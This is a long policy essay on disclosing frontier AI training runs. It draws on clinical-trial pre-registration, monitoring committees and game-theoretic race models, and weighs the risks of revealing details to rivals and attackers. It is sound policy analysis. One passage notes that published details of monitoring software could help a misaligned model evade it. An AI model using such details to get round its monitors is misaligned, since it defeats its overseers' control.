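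Clinical trials normally need approval from an ethics committee before they begin. The committee sees the plan and can ask whether the sponsor has registered the trial, and hospitals and participants also know that the trial exists. Nobody outside an AI company has to approve a training run. The only sign of an unregistered run outside the company might be heavy computing, which could equally come from serving customers.

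A trial also follows a protocol that states in advance what the researchers will do, what they will measure and when they will stop. Sponsors can amend it but must justify the changes. Engineers routinely alter the data, settings and length of a training run in response to what they see, and may not know at the start which abilities will be worth testing. A register could still hold them to a list of tests and reporting dates, but it would be harder to tell whether a departure from the plan was evasion or ordinary engineering.

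The one-year deadline is also far too long for training runs, because a company could finish a 90-day run, release the model and replace it before a report was due. The registry figures come from sponsors who had months to prepare their results, and developers with only days might do worse.

The biggest difference is that AI developers do not need to publish in journals. Researchers depend on publications for jobs and grants, and drug companies use them to persuade doctors. An AI company can post a system card on its website the day it releases a model, and customers can judge the model by trying it.

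## Pre-registration and the secrecy of interim trial results

A registry entry records what a sponsor intended to measure, but the sponsor may still report something else. Several studies have examined whether declaring a plan in advance changes what researchers report. Registering a plan is separate from disclosing interim results, which medical trials usually keep from the public. The reasons for this secrecy are the strongest argument against full live disclosure of training runs, although some of them depend on features unique to trials.

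### Heart trials before and after registration

A trial may measure dozens of outcomes, from deaths to blood pressure. If researchers choose the main outcome after seeing the data, they can often find one that improved. Pre-registration means recording the questions, measures and analysis before seeing the data, so readers can tell if the researchers later changed the main outcome.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none was registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered before publication, and only 2 (8%) found such a benefit. But 12 of those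 25 reported a significant improvement in another heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to make that the main outcome, the success rate might have looked similar to the earlier one.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. About 60% of trials in both periods tested the treatment against a placebo, so tougher comparisons do not explain the fall. Journals' preference for positive results would have raised the figures. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, so new treatments had less to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore do not claim that registration caused the fall.

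Among the trials in their list that counted events such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths, the success rate fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. Easier measures in the early trials therefore don't explain the fall, even though 10 of the 17 early successes were on measures such as weight, blood pressure or the state of an artery, which are easier to improve than the risk of a heart attack. The funding dates are more of a problem for the theory that registration caused the fall. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so most were probably under way before anyone registered them. Registration could have discouraged their researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it came too late to shape the original plans.

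Disappointing results are also common in very large trials in general. Only 33 of the 120 in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Registration probably contributed to the fall in the heart trials, but we can't tell from these data how much.

### Plans that researchers did not follow

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks of 2015, comparing each of the 67 reports with the plan its researchers had recorded before starting. Of these reports, 58 (87%) contained at least one undeclared change from the plan. The reports correctly presented 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new.

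The 87% includes minor lapses, so a better guide to serious ones is the 13 of 67 trials that left out a primary outcome altogether. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge motives, but they cite an earlier review in which outcome switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials.

Researchers sent five medical journals a correction letter for each of 58 misreported trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days, and two of the journals published none. All five had endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to declare changes to a trial's planned outcomes.

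Psychologists have had similar trouble. Aline Claesen and colleagues reported in 2021 that only 2 of 27 pre-registered studies in one journal had followed their plans completely, and that 9 disclosed none of their changes. A public plan lets outsiders detect changes, but researchers may still make them if they expect nobody to check.

Registered reports give researchers less reason to switch outcomes. A journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

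Scheel and colleagues think less selective publication and fewer false positives plausibly explain much of the gap. But researchers choose whether to use the format, and they may use it for riskier ideas or to retest findings they doubt. The evidence is weaker on ordinary pre-registration, where journals don't promise to publish the results. Thomas Schäfer and Marcus Schwarz found in 2019 that 64% of pre-registered psychology papers had positive results, compared with 79% of those that weren't pre-registered. Not every later comparison has found a gap.

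An AI developer has the same opportunity to select results, because it chooses which of many test scores to put in a system card. The nearest equivalent to a registered report would be a binding promise, made before training, to publish the results of certain tests whatever they are.

### Who sees unfinished results

In many large trials, a data monitoring committee reviews the results as they accumulate. Its members are mostly doctors and statisticians who have no other role in the trial and no significant financial ties to the sponsor. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), which would replace a 2006 version, describes the usual arrangement. An independent statistician prepares unblinded results, which are split by treatment group, and presents them to the committee in a session closed to everyone else. The sponsor can join an open session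 about matters such as recruitment, dropouts and late data.

The committee then recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. It may recommend stopping because the treatment seems harmful, because it clearly works, or because the trial has little chance of showing a benefit. The FDA accepts weaker evidence for stopping because of harm than for stopping because of benefit. The sponsor makes the final decision, but the committee gives the sponsor as few figures as possible.

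Sponsors do not see interim results because they could use them to alter the trial in favour of their product, for instance by changing the main outcome to one that was going well. Doctors could do as much damage. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, warned that doctors who thought one treatment was doing better might leave the trial, take patients off the other treatment or interfere with the random allocation. Monitoring committees also withhold information that would reveal the results indirectly. *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board* describes a funder that asked for a trial's chances of success, estimated from the interim results, before paying to extend it. The committee refused because the answer would have revealed those results.

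The LIGHT trial shows how a leak can ruin a study. It tested in nearly 9,000 people whether the weight-loss drug Contrave was safe for the heart. When a quarter of the planned number of major cardiovascular events had occurred, 59 were in the placebo group and 35 were in the drug group. The company, Orexigen, shared these confidential figures with over 100 people and later made them public through a patent application, according to NEJM (2015), the blog of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The trial's executive committee unanimously agreed that it could no longer complete the trial as intended.

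Cleveland Clinic (2016) reported that by the halfway point there had been 102 events on placebo and 90 on the drug. Subtracting the earlier counts leaves 43 on placebo and 55 on the drug, so the apparent benefit had reversed in the newer data. Steven Nissen, who led the trial, told PACE-CME, a medical education site, that this inconsistency demonstrated why interim results should stay confidential. The trial stopped too early to settle whether the drug was safe.

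### How repeated looks produce false positives

Early leads often vanish because small numbers fluctuate, and checking repeatedly gives researchers more chances to be fooled. By convention, they call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If two treatments are equally good, a single look therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive. If five looks used entirely separate data, the chance of at least one false positive would be

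1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23

Successive interim analyses of a trial share most of their data, so the overall false-positive rate is lower than it would be if the analyses were independent. Pocock calculated this rate, along with the stricter significance level that each analysis must meet to keep the overall rate at 5%.

| Number of looks | False-positive rate if looks were independent | Actual rate | Level needed at each look |
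|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% | 0.75% |

He applied this to a lymphoma trial with five looks. At the last look, tumours had shrunk in 53% of patients on one drug combination and 34% on the other. That difference would have been significant in a trial with a single look, but it did not reach the 1.58% level, so he considered it inconclusive.

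Pocock's rule uses the same threshold at every interim look at the data. O'Brien and Fleming's rule, described in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, is much stricter at first. With five looks, the difference needed at the first look is √5 ≈ 2.2 times the difference needed at the last, measured in standard errors (the typical size of a chance fluctuation).

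Checking interim results often adds little risk of a false positive if the threshold for stopping the trial is strict enough. The data monitoring committee for RECOVERY, a British trial of Covid-19 treatments, met every two weeks in spring 2020. Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues (2022) explain in *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* that the committee would consider stopping a treatment early for benefit only if deaths had fallen by at least 3 to 3.5 standard errors. At 3.5 standard errors, one check has a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, so 20 checks have a combined rate of at most about 1%.

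RECOVERY's committee kept its results even from the medicines regulator. In May 2020, a study of hospital records in *The Lancet* linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to 34% higher mortality, and the regulator told RECOVERY's investigators to stop giving it to new patients. The committee refused to show the regulator deaths by treatment group, and recruitment continued. The *Lancet* study was retracted two weeks later. By then RECOVERY had enough data to rule out even a modest benefit from hydroxychloroquine, and the investigators announced this on 5 June. The committee made exceptions for safety. It let regulators see some secondary safety results, and its chair spoke confidentially with the chair of another trial's committee about a possible danger from an antibody treatment.

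In April 2026 the US FDA announced pilot trials in which its scientists, but not the public, can see safety signals and outcomes in real time. According to RAPS's *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials*, these are a Phase 2 trial by AstraZeneca and a Phase 1b trial by Amgen, which come well before the large trials that usually decide whether a drug reaches the market. The agency will monitor high-level signals without collecting all the patient data, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026).

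### Which reasons apply to training runs

Medical researchers keep interim results secret mainly because people who know the results can spoil the experiment. A training run has no patients to recruit and no doctors who could move them between groups. Publishing today's log-perplexity does not affect tomorrow's, unless the attention leads engineers to train differently. The developer's staff already see every result, so publication could not unblind them.

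Repeated looks are a real problem for some measurements. Log-perplexity averages over so many tokens that chance hardly affects it, but a test of a dangerous ability may have only a few dozen tasks. Suppose that a company must act if a model completes at least 25 of 50 hacking tasks. A model that succeeds 40% of the time on average has about a 10% chance of reaching 25 by luck. If the company tests ten checkpoints of this ability, and luck affects each test separately, the chance of at least one false alarm is

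1 − 0.90^10 ≈ 0.65

Requiring a second test with 50 new tasks before acting reduces this to about 10%. Medical trials require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, and the same rule makes sense here because retesting is a small burden compared with missing a dangerous model.

Secrecy makes it easier for a company to report a pass that its model got by chance. A model that succeeds 60% of the time has about a 6% chance of passing by scoring below 25. A company that ran the test ten times and published only the lowest score would have a 45% chance of reporting a pass. Outsiders could correct for this only if they knew how many times the company had run the test.

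Premature conclusions are also a danger in AI, where investors or officials could overreact to one bad checkpoint, much as doctors could have overreacted to LIGHT's first 94 events. This is a reason to publish the number of tests and the margin of error, and to hold back an ambiguous score until after a retest, but it does not justify holding everything back until release.

In medicine, independent people also have access to the results that are withheld. An AI company that cites clinical trials to defend its secrecy should accept a monitoring committee too, and few have anything comparable. The FDA doubts that committees are practical for short trials, but one that met as often as RECOVERY's could meet six times during a 90-day run. The split between open and closed committee sessions would also suit AI. The public could see dates, compute, interruptions and incidents promptly, while the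 committee saw capability scores first.

### A plan filed before a training run

A useful plan would be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. For the 90-day run on 100,000 chips, it might contain these entries:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Predicted compute | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, plus or minus 10% |
| Predicted capability | Log-perplexity of 0.70 to 0.72 on a specified text; 15 to 20 successes on 50 specified hacking tasks |
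| Evaluations | The 50 tasks after every 10^26 FLOP (days 29, 58 and 87) and again after post-training, with one attempt at each task |
| Threshold | 25 successes, confirmed on 50 new tasks |
| Response below the threshold | Continue training and publish the score within 30 days |
| Response above the threshold | Pause, tell the regulator within 72 hours, and resume only after an outside evaluator has approved the security |

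Belfield's list already covers most of the forecasts. The important additions are the exact threshold and the response to each result, because they stop a company from deciding what counts as dangerous after it has seen the score. The company could still run hundreds of other tests, but it would have to report the ones in the plan.

The predictions are useful even if the model stays below every threshold. If the company expected 15 to 20 successes and got 24, its forecasting method would have underestimated the model, which is the dangerous kind of error, and outsiders could reasonably ask for more tests before it trained a larger model.

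*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, an online post, concludes that a similar registry for research is probably not a very good idea, because reviewing entries would take up experts' time and much of the work would remain private. The reviewing burden matters less for training plans, since there are few frontier runs. The post's concern about dangerous information is harder to dismiss. If a company registers a test for skill in making biological weapons and then withholds the score, people will suspect that the score was high, which warns the public but also helps thieves identify a model worth stealing.

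### Fixing a secret plan with a hash

A company can prove later what it planned without publishing the plan at the start. It can do this with a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

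Before training starts, the company adds a long random number to the plan, computes the hash of the whole file and posts the hash in a public register that records the date. After the run, it publishes the plan and the random number. Anyone can then compute the hash and compare it with the one in the register. If the two match, the company wrote the plan no later than that date and has not changed it since.

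The random number stops a rival that knows the standard form from guessing the plan's contents by hashing every plausible combination of compute figures and thresholds and looking for a match. The company could also hash each part of the plan separately, using a different random number for each, so that it could reveal its evaluations and thresholds at release while keeping its compute forecast secret for longer.

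A hash cannot show that the plan was sensible or that the reported results are true. A company could also post hashes of several plans and later reveal whichever fitted best, so the register should accept only one current plan for each numbered run. A company that had broken its plan might never reveal it, so the rules would need a deadline for publication, and a regulator or evaluator should hold a full copy from the beginning. Whoever holds the copy could also warn officials during the run, which nobody could do with the hash alone.

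### Changing the plan

Researchers often have good reasons to change a plan, and Goldacre and colleagues counted any openly declared change as correct reporting. They also added two outcomes to their own study at the end and disclosed the addition. The European Medicines Agency's guideline *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials* covers changes that researchers specify in advance and make in response to interim results. The FDA discourages unplanned changes that interim results may have influenced, unless the sponsor discusses them with the agency first. However, it wants sponsors to act immediately if participants are in imminent danger.

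Engineers often have to adjust a training run within hours, so requiring permission each time would be impractical, and a dated log of the adjustments would be enough. Changes to the planned tests, thresholds and responses are more suspicious, because the company may be making them to avoid an unwelcome result. It should file an amendment for each of these changes, giving its reasons and stating which results it had already seen. If the plan is secret, the company can post a hash of the new version and keep the old hash on the register.

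Companies should be able to tighten a threshold or add a test immediately. If a company wants to loosen a threshold after seeing a score close to it, an outside evaluator should have to agree, and the company should still report the result under the old rule. Suppose a model completes 27 of the 50 tasks and the company discovers that five of the 50 were faulty. Removing those tasks may be right, but readers should see both scores and the explanation.

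An evaluator also has to compare the final report with the training plan. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours to check each trial, so checking a training run should be manageable even if it takes several times longer. The evaluator would need the right to publish discrepancies without the company's approval. Otherwise, its corrections could go unpublished, like the 35 letters that the medical journals did not print.

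## Formal models of races in which rivals can see each other's progress

Anything a developer publishes about a training run also reaches its competitors, who may respond by speeding up or slowing down. Several researchers have tried to predict which they would do using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models use stated assumptions, not data about AI companies, to work out what rational competitors would do, and modest changes to those assumptions can reverse the answer.

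### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability, c, somewhere between 0 and a maximum called µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow it down, so its score is

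score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI. It works with probability s, which depends only on that team's precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which rarely changes the winner if capabilities range up to 10 but often does if they only range up to 0.5.

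Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. One example is a race between two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2.

If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both take every precaution and the risk of disaster is zero. A team that lowered its safety level by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it would also add one percentage point to the risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway, so it would gain nothing.

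If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/2 in equilibrium, so stronger teams are more careful. The stronger team always wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so the winner's safety level averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

If both teams know both capabilities, the gap between them determines the risk. The weaker team can win only by setting its safety level below the leader's by more than the gap. With e = 1 it will do this as long as it keeps some chance of success, because it gets nothing if the leader wins. The leader therefore lowers its own safety level until it equals the gap. To overtake it, the weaker team would then have to abandon all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. For other levels of enmity the rule is

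leader's safety level = gap / e, up to a maximum of 1

Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 5/12, or about 42%, compared with 33% when capabilities are private.

In this example, publishing capabilities makes half of all races more dangerous and the other half safer. If the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2, publication lowers the leader's safety level from 0.75 to 0.3, so the risk rises from 25% to 70%. If they are 1.8 and 0.6, the leader sees that it is far enough ahead to take every precaution, so the risk falls from 10% to zero. The increases in risk outweigh the decreases on average only because a leader that is very far ahead cannot take more than every precaution.

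The formulas give different results for other settings:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When capability matters a great deal (µ = 10), secrecy is much safer than openness. Under secrecy the winner takes risks only if both teams are weak, whereas under openness it takes risks whenever the two are close, which is more common. When both enmity and the importance of capability are low, openness is safer than secrecy. With five teams and µ = 2, the choice hardly matters, because the number of competitors makes the race dangerous either way. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that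 above a critical market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect to be worse off for achieving it.

### Adding luck to the race

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that is ahead by the smallest margin wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, change this assumption. They model two states racing for a dangerous military technology, and give the state with the lower score some chance of winning:

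chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × (A's score − B's score)))

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.3 gives A a 57% chance of winning when m is 1, 86% when m is 6, and almost 100% when m is 20.

The role of luck in a race can change whether openness makes it safer or more dangerous. In a simulation with high enmity (0.9) and µ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above that.

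If two states know that they are equally capable, the equilibrium safety level is 2/(m × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.9, the risk of disaster is 78% when m is 10, 26% when m is 3, and zero when m is 2. When m is low, luck mostly decides the race, and cutting corners on safety gives so little advantage that even close rivals stop doing it. Under secrecy, a state that knows it is weak still cuts corners, because its rival may be weak too and luck sometimes lets it win. Publishing capabilities would show many such states that they are too far behind for the risk to be worthwhile.

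Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles but kept the real number secret. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles rapidly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40. An honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented some of that build-up. The public launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, however, revealed a close race and led the United States to speed up its own programme.

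These cases show that the two effects are plausible, but they do not test the model, because the researchers chose them as illustrations and both countries had many other reasons to compete. The missile case also shows a risk of unverified disclosure, since Soviet boasts alarmed the Americans more than silence might have.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a field's development and high near the end, when everyone knows what to build. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk and the race had become far more intense. If AI follows this pattern, disclosing capabilities would become more dangerous as the goal gets closer.

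### When rivals can respond to each other

Both models let each competitor make only one decision about safety. Live disclosure would matter more to companies that can keep adjusting their plans. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this situation in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and find that secrecy can make the race more dangerous.

In one model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant fraction g of full speed. The risk of disaster begins when the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. The firms can "pace" by advancing exactly as fast as safety research. Each is tempted to go faster, but knows that its rival may find out and start racing too.

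Suppose that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a time L, until it deploys them. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to full speed can build a lead of

L × (1 − g)

before its rival notices. If the delay is six months and safety research advances at half of full speed, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh show that this matters only for intermediate levels of danger. When the danger is low enough, the firms cannot sustain pacing however short the delay. When it is high enough, they can do so however long the delay. In between, pacing can last only if the delay is below a critical length, at which secretly breaking away becomes as profitable as pacing.

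They conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an embedded evaluator such as METR. This is the clearest theoretical argument for disclosing progress with little delay, but it shows only that disclosure can make restraint possible. Whatever the delay, both firms racing is also an equilibrium, so two companies that expect each other to race could still race while watching each other's progress live. In this version of the model, a system also creates no risk until it is deployed, which leaves out the dangers of internal use that METR describes.

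An earlier paper by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), examines how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped for good. If the news is slow, a firm loses too much by stopping first, and endless racing can become self-enforcing. Fast enough news rules this out when each firm is sure the other is rational.

Doubts about a rival complicate this result. In the paper's numerical example, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that the other is rational rather than a fanatic who will never stop. When news is fairly slow, two rational firms can still stop together at an agreed moment. Faster news can prevent this, because each firm would rather continue until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. If news then becomes about four times faster, cooperation is possible again, because a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow quickly. This pattern occurs in the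 example only when the estimated chance is between about 7% and 12%, so it is a narrow exception to the case for faster news.

### Position, methods and precautions

Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. compare private with public information about capability. Live disclosure could also reveal a company's methods or precautions, which would have quite different effects.

A log-perplexity score or a run's planned end date shows how far ahead a company is, and this information can make a close, decisive race more dangerous.

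Details of the training settings show how the company made its progress, and a rival can use them to catch up. Neither of these two models allows for this, because each competitor's capability stays fixed whatever it learns. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) does model knowledge sharing. A leader gives a laggard some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can enforce itself, but when the rewards for being first are high, whether it can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is. In this model, a leader that published everything would have no knowledge left to trade for the laggard's restraint.

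Incident reports, the share of compute used for safety, and the results of safety audits show how carefully a company works. If companies disclosed these, each could promise to keep up its precautions as long as its rivals did the same, and could check whether they had. But a company that saw a rival cutting corners might copy it.

These models therefore support publishing precautions sooner and in more detail than capability scores when a race is close. But disclosing a precaution can also reveal a developer's progress. When Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next training run to improve security and alignment, it showed that it was taking precautions but also told its competitors they had at least six extra weeks to catch up.

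### The argument that shared methods end the race

The AI Futures Project, whose plan would make nearly all AI research public, claims that sharing methods would remove the reason to race. It considers unpublished methods the main advantage AI companies have over one another. If every company had to share its discoveries immediately, none would gain much by hurrying to make them first.

This claim contradicts the assumption that the winner of the race keeps a large prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues define enmity as the opportunity cost of losing, which would be small if the loser could immediately copy the winner's work. This plan would make capabilities public, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of that case, a leader takes every precaution once enmity is close enough to zero.

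However, sharing methods would also narrow the gap between competitors. Under public information, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by e, so sharing raises safety only if it reduces e by a larger proportion than it reduces the gap. If the gap is 0.4 and e is 1, the safety level is 0.4. If sharing reduces the gap to 0.1 and e to 0.5, the safety level falls to 0.2. If it instead reduces e to 0.1, the safety level rises to 1, and the leader takes every precaution.

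How far e would fall depends on companies' other advantages. The company with the most chips could use a shared method on the largest scale, and a company with many customers would still profit from releasing a better model a month early. Some methods would also stay private. The AI Futures Project very roughly guesses that about two thirds of algorithmic progress would leak under its scheme. Sharing methods would probably weaken the incentive to race, but it is much less certain to remove it.

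### Which conditions hold now

We can't tell from the models which of their conditions describes AI development today. Amodei has remarked that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests a close race. In a close race, publishing capabilities is most dangerous if a small lead decides the outcome. But nobody has measured how decisive a small lead is in AI, and AI may not have a single finish line. Companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, and each new AI model brings another chance.

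Some evidence suggests that companies want to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so," and Amodei agreed. If they meant it, their situation is closer to the case where faster disclosure helps. But they could easily say this without meaning it, and two executives cannot speak for every competitor.

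The formal models probably exaggerate how much live disclosure would change what rivals know. Companies can already test each other's released AI systems, so live disclosure would mainly add information about unreleased ones. This would limit both the harm from revealing a close race and the benefit from revealing a wide gap.

The models also leave out everyone except the competitors, including regulators who could stop a reckless company and victims who could replace a stolen password after reading an incident notice. Even if publishing capabilities did make rivals less careful, that harm would have to be weighed against what others could do with the information. Measuring how competitors have reacted to real disclosures would help show how large the harm is.

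## What rivals and attackers could gain from live disclosure

Publishing a fact about a training run does harm only if it helps people who could not have learned it another way. Competitors can test each other's released models and hire each other's staff. Foreign intelligence agencies can also study satellite images and break into company networks. Most criminals have fewer sources, so they could learn more from a public report than a state could.

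| Item | What outsiders can already infer | What a competitor would gain | What a foreign state or criminal would gain | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run dates | Rough timing, from past releases | A likely release date to beat | The week when finished weights will first exist | Announce the start; give the expected end date to officials and evaluators |
| Total compute | An estimate that can be wrong by a factor of 30 | The approximate cost of the run | The number of chips needed to match it | Publish a range |
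| Cluster location | Most very large sites, from satellite images | Very little | Which of several sites holds the new model | Publish total capacity; give the address to the government |
| Loss curve | Almost nothing before release | How efficient the developer's methods are | The same | Publish single scores after a delay, without compute |
| Evaluation results | The abilities of released models | Which abilities are within reach | Which unreleased model is worth stealing | Publish whether the model crossed a threshold; give scores to a trusted recipient |
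| Methods | Some, from papers and former staff | Techniques to copy without paying for the research | The same, and more ability from a limited supply of chips | Withhold, or publish after a long delay |
| Incident details | Whatever victims or researchers notice | Faults to look for in its own systems | An attack to repeat until someone fixes the flaw | Publish a short notice at once and the details after repairs |

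Training run dates matter mainly to competitors. Belfield expects companies to worry that rivals would change their plans to beat an announced date, and a rival in a close race might do so by cutting its safety tests short. A start notice is less useful to rivals than an expected end date, because outsiders don't know how long the run and later testing will take.

Anyone can roughly estimate a run's cost from its total compute. If they knew that the 90-day example run used 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and on which chips, they could calculate that it took about 216 million chip-hours, which would cost $432 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. If the developer published only a range of 2 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the cost estimate would widen to between about $280 million and $560 million, but the public would still learn that the run had passed California's threshold.

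The location of the cluster is becoming hard to hide, and a state can find a one-gigawatt site without disclosure. Belfield argues that a cluster of that size makes economic sense only for a frontier training run, since it would be too big to serve customers efficiently. Disclosing both the site and the dates is more sensitive, because an attacker would then know where the finished weights will be and when.

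A loss curve can reveal how efficient a developer's training methods are. Suppose a rival needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP to reach a certain log-perplexity and sees that the developer reached it on the same text with 10^26. The rival learns that methods three times as efficient exist, though not what they are. It might spend more looking for them, or try to hire the engineers who know them.

Disclosing the methods themselves would do the most commercial damage, and the developer could never undo it. It would also help a state that cannot buy enough advanced chips. A method that halves the compute needed for a given level of ability would help such a state as much as doubling its chip supply.

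Details of safety work vary more in risk. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch violations by hostile users or misaligned models. A company can usually describe how it trains a model to be honest without exposing a weakness, but a description of its monitoring software could help a person evade it, or a model if the description ends up in its training data. Charnock and colleagues would therefore send such details only to trusted recipients.

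### Facts that reveal more together

Belfield wants the items in a notice to be checkable against one another so that outsiders can catch false figures. Competitors can use the same relationships between items to work out a figure the developer has withheld. For example, training compute is roughly 6 × weights × tokens, so if a developer publishes its compute and its number of tokens, competitors can estimate the size of its model.

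Ranges reduce this problem. If the developer gives its compute as 2 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP and its data as 30 to 60 trillion tokens, the number of weights could be anywhere between

2 × 10^26 / (6 × 6 × 10^13) ≈ 0.56 trillion

4 × 10^26 / (6 × 3 × 10^13) ≈ 2.2 trillion

The rival can use these ranges to narrow the size only to within a factor of four. An auditor would have just as much trouble using them to spot a moderate lie, so a trusted recipient should also get the exact figures.

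Combining several companies' figures protects them less than it would in an industry with hundreds of firms. If three companies used 300 million chip-hours in total, one that used 120 million would know the other two used 180 million between them. With only two companies, each could work out the other's figure exactly.

Delay works best for information that loses its value quickly. A release date stops being useful to competitors on the day itself. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies tell auditors and regulators how an internal model is related to their other models a little before they tell the public. But a method stays valuable until rivals find it or something better, which may take years.

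### How drug companies react to each other's failures

Nobody has measured how AI companies respond to live disclosure. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where companies often learn that a competitor has abandoned a drug while they are still testing a similar one.

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed 10,639 drug projects in Phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works, between 1997 and 2014. He compared projects whose developers had recently learned of a competitor's failure with projects of the same age, for the same group of diseases, whose developers had not. The response depended on how similar the failed drug was:

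| Failed drug | Change in the rate at which companies dropped their own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | 109% higher |
| Different disease, same mechanism | 17% higher |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No significant change |

Companies dropped an average of 1.2% of projects each quarter, so a 109% rise would bring the rate to about 2.5%. They reacted to the closest failures within six months.

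In 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacodastat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same mechanism, and Bristol-Myers stopped three trials of its own version. A public log of an AI training run might similarly show that a new model design had failed at large scale, which would save every rival the cost of trying it.

Similar drugs could have failed around the same time for the same reason, without anyone learning from anyone else. Krieger checked this by looking only at young projects, most of which would not yet have had results from their own trials. The response to the closest failures was about the same.

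Krieger also estimated that without this learning, companies would have run Phase II projects for another 1,683 quarters in total. At about $1.3 million a quarter, this comes to

1,683 × $1.3 million ≈ $2.2 billion

Averaged over all the projects, that is only about $200,000 each. The estimate assumes that companies would have started the same projects either way. Krieger also cannot tell whether they were right to stop.

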